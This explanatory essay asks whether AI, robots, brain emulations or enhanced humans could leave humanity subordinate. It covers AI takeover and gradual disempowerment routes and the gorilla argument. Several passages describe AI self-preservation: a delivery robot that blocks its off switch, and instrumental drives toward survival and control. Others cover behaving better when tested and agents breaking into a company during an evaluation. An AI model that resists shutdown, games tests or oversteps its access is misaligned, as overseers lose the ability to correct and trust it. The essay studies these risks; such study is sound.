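# Whether rapid progress in AI, robotics and medicine could leave humans subordinate to other kinds of intelligence

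## The claim, what it means, and where it comes from

The idea that humans could come under the power of other minds is older than the computer. Its present form draws on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and medical technology. The claim is that advances in these fields could together produce minds able to decide what happens to humanity, while humanity lost the ability to decide for itself.

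The claim involves four kinds of mind: AI systems, robots controlled by them, brain emulations and enhanced humans. AI systems are programs that do work that otherwise needs human thought, and an AI agent is one that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Robots controlled by AI systems can also act on the physical world. A brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Enhancement means a medical or genetic alteration that raises a person's abilities above what they would otherwise have been. It might involve choosing embryos or using a brain-computer interface, which links the brain to a computer. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly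 every field that matters, though some versions of the claim require much less capable minds.

### What "subordinate" means

Humans would be subordinate, in the sense used here, if they could not set the terms of their own future because another party held the deciding power, even if that party treated them well. The nearest idea in political philosophy is domination, which Philip Pettit of Princeton University has spent decades developing. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave counted as wholly unfree no matter how much leeway the master gave. On his account, one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, even if it never uses that power. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening any of these.

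His everyday example is a worker whose employer could fire them for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer is easygoing and lets the worker say anything at election time, the worker still speaks by permission, which the employer could withdraw after a change of mood.

People can be subordinate and still be treated well, as the easygoing employer's worker is. They can also be less clever than others without being subordinate. Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and people with very unequal talents can pass it. A patient may know almost nothing of medicine, but the surgeon cannot operate without her consent, and she can always go elsewhere. Subordination also differs from extinction. An asteroid could kill everyone without any other mind ruling anybody, and a subordinate humanity might be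 numerous, healthy and long-lived.

(Philosophers also use "subordination" more narrowly. For Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit disputes, it holds only between individual human beings, and only where they register the difference in power. On that usage no state, company or machine could subordinate anyone. Pettit's "domination" has neither restriction, so it is the better guide here.)

Pettit also holds that a party able to interfere with you has you in its power even if it is unlikely to act, but only once it exists. The possibility that such a party will come to exist gives you reason to worry in proportion to its probability, but does not mean that anyone dominates you yet. So the prospect of a machine that could overrule humanity does not make anyone its subject today.

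Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will or intentions. Hamilton is concerned instead with the companies behind the algorithms, which have real power over users whether or not software can dominate. By Pettit's fairly undemanding definition, an agent is a system that reliably brings about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. An AI agent that makes and revises plans seems to fit. But Pettit also requires that a dominating party be aware of its power, and it is less clear what would count as awareness in a program.

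Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, has made the most direct use of these ideas. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 that, with luck, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence were kind, people would be like its pets, free only as long as it allowed. Consulting people before acting would not solve this, because citizens can live freely under a government only if they can ultimately remove it, and a superintelligence could presumably thwart any attempt to do that. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intellect, and the usual checks on power may depend on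 this.

Not everyone agrees that subordination would be a disaster. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replaces the friendly machine in Sparrow's argument with a perfectly good God, who could also interfere at will and whom nobody could remove from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should then hope that God does not exist, so anyone who would welcome such a God has to give up one of the premises. This is a fair challenge to the view that subordination is always bad, but it gives no reason to doubt that people under a benevolent superintelligence would be subordinate, which is the question here.

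### From Butler to Hawking

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. The letter is partly a joke, but it anticipates a surprising amount of the later debate. Butler argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them as the dominant one on earth. He predicted that humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than before. Machines could not reproduce without human help, so each side depended on the other, but he thought this check was weakening as more people spent their lives tending machines. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun.

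Butler did not explain how machines would come to outthink people. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, offered an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in his essay on the "singularity", Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper nonetheless begins by asserting that human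 survival depends on building such a machine early. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that today's AI systems support.

Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, added an argument about competition. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that economic incentives drive automation forward and that arms races push armies to give weapons more autonomy, so that nobody can easily stop. A machine need not start out intending to rule. Among machines that modify themselves, those that drift towards something like a will to survive are the most likely to resist being switched off. The reviewer John Durant objected that computers are "expressions of our power" and that people use them, not the reverse. Warwick's timetable also proved too short. The book's publicity promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. He later looked to implants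 as a way for people to keep pace with machines.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, treated genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics as one problem because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying robot or organism can multiply out of control. Joy also feared that genetic engineering might divide humanity into "separate and unequal species" and so undermine the equality that democracy depends on.

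Joy's essay quotes a disturbing passage that he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski considered a future in which machines can do everything better than people. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the system grew too complex for human judgement and switching it off would amount to suicide. He thought this would happen without people knowingly surrendering power or machines seizing it. If people did keep control of the machines, he thought, only a tiny elite would have it, and that elite would no longer need anyone else's work.

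Joy's answer was relinquishment, an agreement to give up certain lines of research. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but conceded that technologies with large commercial markets would be much harder to give up. He also forecast that molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, but they have not yet arrived.

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about altered people as well as machines. In essays published in October 2018, seven months after his death, he predicted that people this century would learn to edit traits such as intelligence and aggression. He worried that the wealthy would control the means, according to Stanley-Becker (2018), in *Stephen Hawking feared race of 'superhumans' able to manipulate their own DNA*. "Unimproved humans" would be unable to compete, and would presumably die out or "become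 unimportant", as quoted in Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?* Unimportance is close to subordination as defined above. Superhumans would not have to be hostile to bring it about; they would only have to make the important decisions without other humans.

### Six conditions

These writers disagree about how humans would become subordinate, but their arguments depend on the same six assumptions, all of which must hold for the claim to come true.

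1. Other minds exceed unaided people in the abilities that give power, such as planning, research, persuasion and the use of weapons. Brilliance at chess would not do. The standard precedent is the position of humans over the other apes.
2. These minds pursue aims that people did not set, or people cede decisions to them. This is where alignment comes in, the degree to which a system, whether an AI or an institution, does what people want. A very able system that did only what people wanted, and left the deciding to them, would be a tool.
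3. They can act physically and sustain themselves without human labour. Butler's check belongs here: as long as machines need human hands for repairs and electricity, people can withhold them.
4. People cannot keep up by enhancing themselves. If implants or genetics raised everyone's abilities as fast as machines improved, the gap would never open.
5. People do not or cannot stop the process. "Do not" covers the case in which stopping is possible and the incentives are against it, as Warwick and Joy both feared.
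6. The result lasts. Minsky thought that once computers had control, people might never get it back. If they could get it back within a few years, the episode would look more like an occupation than a change of ruler.

All six conditions must hold, so the claim cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The conditions are not independent, because minds far superior to ours would also be harder to stop and harder to dislodge afterwards. Evidence for the first condition is therefore some evidence for the fifth and sixth, and multiplying the six probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk. At 80 percent each, for example, that calculation gives a joint probability of only about 26 percent.

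### Three routes

The conditions take different forms depending on how the power changes hands.

A takeover happens when AI systems seize decision-making power against human wishes. It requires all six conditions, including the stronger form of the second, that the systems pursue aims people did not set. Physical independence could come late. A system might at first get people to do its manual work by paying, deceiving or threatening them, much as slave owners lived off the labour of those they ruled. But relying on people would give them leverage over it, so a takeover without robots would be fragile.

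In a gradual handover, people lose control without anyone seizing it. This is Kaczynski's drift, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues have since developed a version they call gradual disempowerment, where disempowerment means humanity's loss of its ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The second condition holds here because people cede decisions to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason. The systems need not have hidden aims or be superintelligent, as long as they are better or cheaper than people at most work that matters. The fifth condition is met by default if no single step seems worth fighting over. Physical independence is not needed at the start, but once machines do the physical work too, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being necessary. It is unclear who would rule at the end of this process. If power has passed to many AI-run firms and offices, there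 may be no single will behind it, and Pettit's "domination" fits less well than it does for a takeover, but people would still be unable to set the terms of their future.

Hawking's worry is rule by an enhanced minority. The superior minds in this case are human, so they have their own aims and bodies to act with from the outset. The fourth condition has a different meaning here. Enhancement works, but most people cannot get it because it is too expensive, the law prevents it, or they have already been born and the alteration has to happen in an embryo. If the minority still relies on everyone else's labour, the majority can strike, and only capable robots would take away that power. Kaczynski's elite is similar, but its superiority lies in the machines it commands rather than in its own brains. A genetic elite can more easily make its rule permanent, since children can inherit the alterations.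 But it would form slowly, because a child with an advantage fixed at conception takes about twenty years to grow up, and AI systems will have changed a great deal by then.

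## Humans and the other apes: does greater intelligence bring rule?

The usual precedent for one kind of mind ruling another is human rule over the other great apes. Gorillas and chimpanzees are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest the apes keep and whether anyone may hunt them. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) describes gorillas as dependent on human goodwill, with poachers killing them while conservationists try to save them. Mountain gorillas have done comparatively well. Their numbers have grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because governments and charities pay rangers and vets to look after them. The gorillas had no say in this and could do nothing if the money ran out.

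### The argument in steps

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the human version of this predicament the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the definition of the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligence.

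1. Humans hold the deciding power over the other great apes.
2. They hold it because they are more intelligent, since the apes are stronger.
3. Machines could come to exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed apes, or by more.
4. Greater intelligence would do for machines what it did for humans.
5. Therefore humanity's future would depend on what the machines decided.

Machines could subordinate humans without hating them. Most of the people who cleared gorilla forest for farms and mines had no ill will toward gorillas and probably never thought about them.

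Humans clearly hold this power over apes, but we cannot predict from this comparison whether machines will get that far ahead of humans. The comparison has to support the claims that intelligence explains human power and that this explanation also applies to machines.

### What gave humans their power

Humans came to dominate the other apes as their numbers and practical knowledge grew, not when their brains reached their present size. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people have had brains this large for well over a hundred thousand years. For nearly all of that time, they were scattered foragers who threatened no other ape with extinction.

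Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual people are not clever enough to survive by their wits, and depend on know-how built up over generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. They were eating nardoo, a local fern, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found supporting evidence when they gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children of two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning by watching others.

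Bostrom also gives culture a role, saying that a modest human advantage in general intelligence compounded because each generation built on the last. The disagreement is about how much of humans' power came from individual intelligence and how much from culture and numbers, and the answer affects what machines would need in order to rule. One brilliant enough machine could be dangerous by itself if individual intelligence gave humans their power. But if culture and numbers did, a single brilliant machine would be like a naked human among gorillas, who may be the cleverest animal in the forest but commands none of the others. The danger would then come from a large population of machines that communicate, divide the work and build on one another's results, even if none was cleverer than a good engineer.

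On balance, the cultural explanation is the more worrying one for people. Language did much to let humans accumulate knowledge, and AI systems can now use it. Campanella (2024), writing in Project Syndicate, suggests that a system able to tell its own stories would end the "intellectual monopoly" on which human supremacy has rested. AI systems also start with most of what humans have written down. Educating a person takes about twenty years, and most of what they know is lost when they die, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes and run thousands of copies at once. People have to share what they learn by talking, but copies of a model trained on different material can combine the changes to their internal settings during training, so that each ends up with what all of them learned.

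This advantage has limits. Companies control the training in which the pooling happens, and a model in ordinary use seldom keeps what it learns in one conversation, so its copies have to leave one another notes, much as people do. Copies of one model also share its blind spots. And while no gorilla has ever used a human invention against humans, people can use what machines produce, for example by studying a machine's proof or taking a drug it designed.

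That last point holds only while people can follow what the machines are doing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people will be able to do so for long. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports his remarks at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026. Hinton said that machines might understand things human brains cannot, just as rats cannot understand prime numbers. He added that machines might also switch to internal languages that are more efficient than ours but that nobody can read.

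### Whether "smarter" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and no common scale, so the comparison makes no sense. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Since engineering always involves trade-offs, Kelly expected many kinds of specialised artificial minds, none of them better than people at everything.

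Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them. Russell seems right that one species can dominate another without being better at everything, but his example doesn't show which abilities matter. Anyone who uses the gorilla argument has to name them, and the earlier list of planning, research, persuasion and the use of weapons is one attempt. Kelly's forecast of specialised minds also looks much less plausible now that one language model can write software, translate and do advanced mathematics.

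He has a better point about how much intelligence can achieve by itself. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A superintelligence would also need laboratories and time, which probably limits how fast it could acquire new powers. This is less reassuring about power over people. Humans displaced gorillas without needing particle physics, and a machine trying to outmanoeuvre governments could do a good deal with existing technology.

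### Ability and the wish to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, grants that machines could in principle surpass the human mind, but asks why they would want to be in charge. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it does not determine what the goal is. He argues that some humans become despots because natural selection shaped our species that way, and that people who expect the same of machines are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself.

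Russell agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, will not cause it to refuse to drive to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Pinker concludes from it that a clever machine has no built-in urge to dominate, but Bostrom concludes that it has no built-in kindness either.

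They disagree about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same intermediate ones, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with nearly everything. Suppose a delivery robot scores one point for each parcel, could deliver a hundred more before it wears out, and learns that its operators are about to switch it off. Blocking the switch would take as long as delivering two parcels, so the robot would score 98 more points by blocking it and none by permitting the shutdown. The same reasoning applies if the goal is mathematical proofs or paper clips, and it doesn't depend on the robot feeling fear or pride. Russell therefore thinks it makes no difference if engineers leave out a desire for self-preservation, because the machine will acquire it anyway, as a subgoal "of any objective we do build in". Rogelberg (2025), in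 *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton also expects any smart agent to soon form two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

"Any objective" is too strong, though. A robot with one parcel left to deliver would gain nothing by resisting, and a system whose score fell whenever it exceeded its permissions might do best by stopping. Even a selfish machine does better to obey when resistance would probably fail, but this offers less protection as the machine becomes more capable. The calculation also assumes an agent that chooses its actions by how well their consequences serve a lasting aim. Training leaves today's systems with a mixture of habits, and nobody knows how closely these systems resemble such an agent.

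Wanting resources is different from wanting to rule. A bank, for example, seeks money without trying to govern anybody. But taking resources can still deprive others of control over their future, as happened to the gorillas when farmers took their forest with no wish to govern them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Apes had no part in making humans, but people decide what an AI system trains on, test it, and can refuse to release it. Bostrom says the one advantage humans have over the gorillas is that "we get to make the first move". Pinker finds it bizarre to think engineers would fail to build in safeguards, since they built them into table saws and cars without any new moral philosophy. But he was writing in 2015 and expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for corrections. Progress since then has been much faster than he expected.

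Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, and that advanced societies had Chernobyl and Fukushima despite having such a culture. He mainly objects to the usual way of building AI, which is to give the machine a fixed objective. Engineers cannot write down everything people care about, and the machine has no reason to protect whatever they leave out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell answers that the program might well understand this but would not be concerned about those problems.

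Engineers also have less control over the result than the word "design" implies. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, but they cannot then determine its aims by examining those numbers. Hinton worries that a system might detect a test and behave better during it. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had designed them to do so.

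Russell has proposed using the first move differently, by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 10 to its owner. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0. If it lets the owner, who knows the plan's true value, decide whether to cancel it, the average is 5, because the plan brings 10 half the time and is cancelled the other half. So the machine has its own reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears once the machine is sure it knows what the owner wants or concludes that the owner is a poor judge, as a much more intelligent machine might.

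Humans need not share the apes' fate, because people can influence AI systems in a way that no ape could influence humans. But that influence is imperfect, and people have to use it in time.

Another objection is that clever people do not generally rule less clever ones. Physicists rarely become presidents, and many rulers have been less intelligent than their own officials. The best reply is that people differ much less in ability from one another than they do from apes. Clever people are also few, need others to grow their food, and live under laws they did not write. Machines might be much further ahead of us, and they could be numerous. Where a whole society has had better ships, weapons and administration than its neighbours, it has often ruled them, although the people on both sides were equally intelligent. This is some evidence for the cultural explanation of human power.

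It is also a large concession to the objection, since much of the power then comes from organisation and numbers. Nobody knows how power grows with intelligence between the level of a very clever person and that of a mind as far above us as we are above gorillas, because there are no examples. A machine slightly better than the best human strategist might have no more power than a gifted civil servant.

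### The baby and its mother

Hinton accepts most of the gorilla argument but thinks he has found an exception, which he presented on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that technology companies' plan to keep AI systems submissive will fail because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways round any restraint. They might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him as saying that there is only one model of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". The baby cannot outwit or overpower her, but its crying works because she cares about it. Hinton therefore wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into AI systems, though he admitted he did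 not know how.

An AI system would need more than a friendly manner. It would have to care about how people actually are rather than whether they complain, since it could stop the complaints without helping anyone. Its care would also have to outweigh its other goals. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton said at a 2026 conference in Toronto that AI systems must care more about people than about themselves. Finally, the care would have to last as the system changed itself, because a system that can rewrite its own code could delete it. Hinton's answer is that the system would not want to, just as a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries but would not choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

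Hinton claims this only for "most" of these artificial mothers, and expects the caring ones to protect people from the rest. That requires the caring systems to be at least as powerful as the others, while companies are competing on ability. Hinton also told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts. Natural selection favors these instincts because a mother whose infants die leaves no descendants. An AI system's success has no comparable link to human welfare unless its makers create one.

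In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Csaba Balogh (2026) has tried to build a toy version of this proposal. He reverses the roles, so that a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves. In the child's small simulated world, people sometimes ask for water, which may be poisoned, and the child must choose between helping them within two steps and continuing a task of its own that earns it a reward. Balogh first proves that if neither a network's objective nor its inputs reflect what happens to the other person, it learns in exactly the same way whatever counts as harm, so care has to come from outside. This is a reason to doubt that machines will become kind simply by becoming more intelligent.

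Balogh then shows why a mild preference for helping is not enough. Suppose helping a thirsty person is worth 1 to the network, and ignoring them to pursue its own task is worth more. If a rule multiplies the value of harmful acts by 0.2, the network helps only while the task is worth less than 5. A fixed penalty also fails if the task can become valuable enough. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes harmful actions before the network compares the values of the rest. Another rule rejects any later learning step that would damage the network's judgement of harm. Networks with this protection produced no harmful words in 270 episodes of speech and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

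Balogh's proof shows that care can survive further learning when the whole world is small enough to write down and the network cannot tamper with the veto. Hinton hopes that a system able to remove its own care would choose to keep it, but Balogh says he has no general result on that. He also did not test the case that matters, a child more capable than its mother.

The critics mostly attack the metaphor. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told Egan that it is the wrong framing and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, would rather see people and AI systems form collaborative relationships. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it, and a simulation guarantees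 nothing once incentives change. Machines may not need the same chemistry, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but the lack of a guarantee is a problem. Balogh's results provide one only for a miniature world.

Another difficulty is that, even if everything works, the weaker party in Hinton's example is not in charge. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where the family lives and what it eats. The example shows that a more intelligent party can treat a less intelligent one very well, and that the weaker party's needs can strongly affect what the stronger one does.

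Real mothers also prepare their children to manage without them. B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik to argue that good care builds the other person's ability to act independently. Care that does everything for people would leave them, in a phrase he takes from Russell, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In Toronto, Hinton showed a slide saying that AI mothers would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", so these children would never grow up to take over from the mother.

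### Kind rulers and welcome successors

Some people would accept this, and a few look forward to being replaced altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and later wrote that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2015) expects human thought to have been a brief precursor to a machine culture lasting billions of years, mostly away from Earth, though he doesn't quite recommend it.

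Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), thinks people should prepare for succession and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most resources and power. The last reason is the central assumption of the gorilla argument. Sutton adds little support for it, so the doubts about culture, numbers and design apply to his argument too.

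In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says a more common view in San Francisco is "handover", in which people survive and let AI run things. She describes a developer at a large AI company who did not want a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently, but thought the only other likely outcome was death. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive, and would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

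The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, makes a different case for not fearing the machines. He argues that they would have little reason to fight us over the Earth, because people need its thin, wet surface and computers work better in a cold vacuum. They would also have good reason to keep us, since people already mine the rare earths, make the chips and build the power stations that AI needs. A machine would not need much intelligence to let people keep believing that this work was their own idea. Stock concedes that a superintelligence could get rid of us by waiting a century, until people depended on it for transport, trade and food, and then switching itself off.

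This argument for human survival depends on people remaining useful, and capable robots would make them less so. It is a joke with some truth in it as a description of the present, but companies and governments build data centres for their own reasons and could stop, which real servants cannot always do. If Stock's future did come about, people would be alive and working towards goals that something else had chosen.

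Teslo objects to handover on these grounds. People would be comfortable but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She cannot see what democracy would mean under this arrangement, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Alexander assumes that the machine is benevolent, but she doubts that anyone could establish this. A defender could reply that a truly aligned AI would let people govern themselves if they wanted to. Perhaps it would, but they would then be governing themselves by its permission, as Pettit's worker speaks by the employer's.

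## AI that does AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Machines can get as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas only if someone does the necessary research, and I. J. Good expected the machines to do it themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are now trying to hand much of their own research to AI systems, and in 2026 both published figures on their progress. This progress matters to the first of the six conditions, superior ability, because a system that improves its own successors might quickly pass the best humans even if it starts some way behind them.

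### How the loop works

A company trains a model and sets many copies of it to work on AI research. The copies write code, run experiments and propose changes to how the company trains its models. Some of these changes raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips produce a more capable model. The company then gives the same work to the new model, which finds improvements that the old one missed.

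The training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Machines that can do AI research might still not set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more effort than the last, and AI researchers may not improve enough to make up for that.

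The outcome depends on how large a further gain each gain in ability produces. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by efficiency, with the number of human researchers and chips held fixed. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent, progress speeds up by itself. If it raises the rate by less than 1 percent, growth slows, and at exactly 1 percent growth stays steady.

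Suppose AI takes a year to double in capability on some scale. The next doubling requires twice as large a gain. If the more capable system does research 2.5 times as fast, that doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 years. If it does research only 1.6 times as fast, the doubling takes 1.25 years. The table continues both cases and shows the steady case between them, in which every doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Research 1.6 times as fast each time | 2 times | 2.5 times |
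|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Third | 18.8 | 12 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 23.4 | 12 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 29.3 | 12 | 4.9 |

After five years, ability has doubled three times in the fading loop, an eightfold increase, and five times in the steady loop, a 32-fold increase. In the accelerating loop, the first five doublings take about 40 months and all later ones fit within about 20 more, so ability would mathematically become infinite at the end of the fifth year. Some limit would obviously prevent this, but nobody knows how high it is.

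The multiplier can also change over time. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Progress is fast at first, but even cutting that stage's cost to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

Sceptics often argue that hardware will limit progress, since new chips take years to design and factories take years to build. Better software could still make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, but researchers need chips to find out which software is better. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments, and only 10 percent for the final training of its products.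 Many past software improvements also worked best in very large models, so they might have done little if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

More capable AI models also bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the technological one and find that together they can overcome diminishing returns. If the combined loops are only just strong enough, explosive growth may still take many decades to appear, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

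### What the companies measured

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" about 1 percent of the company's AI research and development work in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Leading means that Claude did the work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They can rate far more of it than people could read, but they may overrate work that resembles their own.

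The rise is steep, but Claude doing 26 percent of the work doesn't mean that research went 26 percent faster. If Claude had done its share instantly and nothing else had changed, the research would still have taken 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about a third. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people have to wait for one another or spend time checking Claude's work.

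The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that human review of that code has already become the bottleneck. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic could let Claude review the code too, but then people would know less about what they were building.

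OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how heavily researchers rely on agents, not how much the agents achieve, since an agent can run all night without producing anything of value. Researchers also ran more experiments than before, but they had more chips.

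OpenAI had another AI system classify whether the agents' sessions succeeded, with difficulty estimated by how long a person would take. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The label "intern" seems about right, since high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

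In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results would be hard to reconcile with a feedback loop in which AI is already accelerating AI research. Naam, like the company in its post, distinguishes heavy use of agents from faster progress.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then gives the model the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. This length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

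The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but it later made a correction to its method that cut recent values by up to a fifth. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

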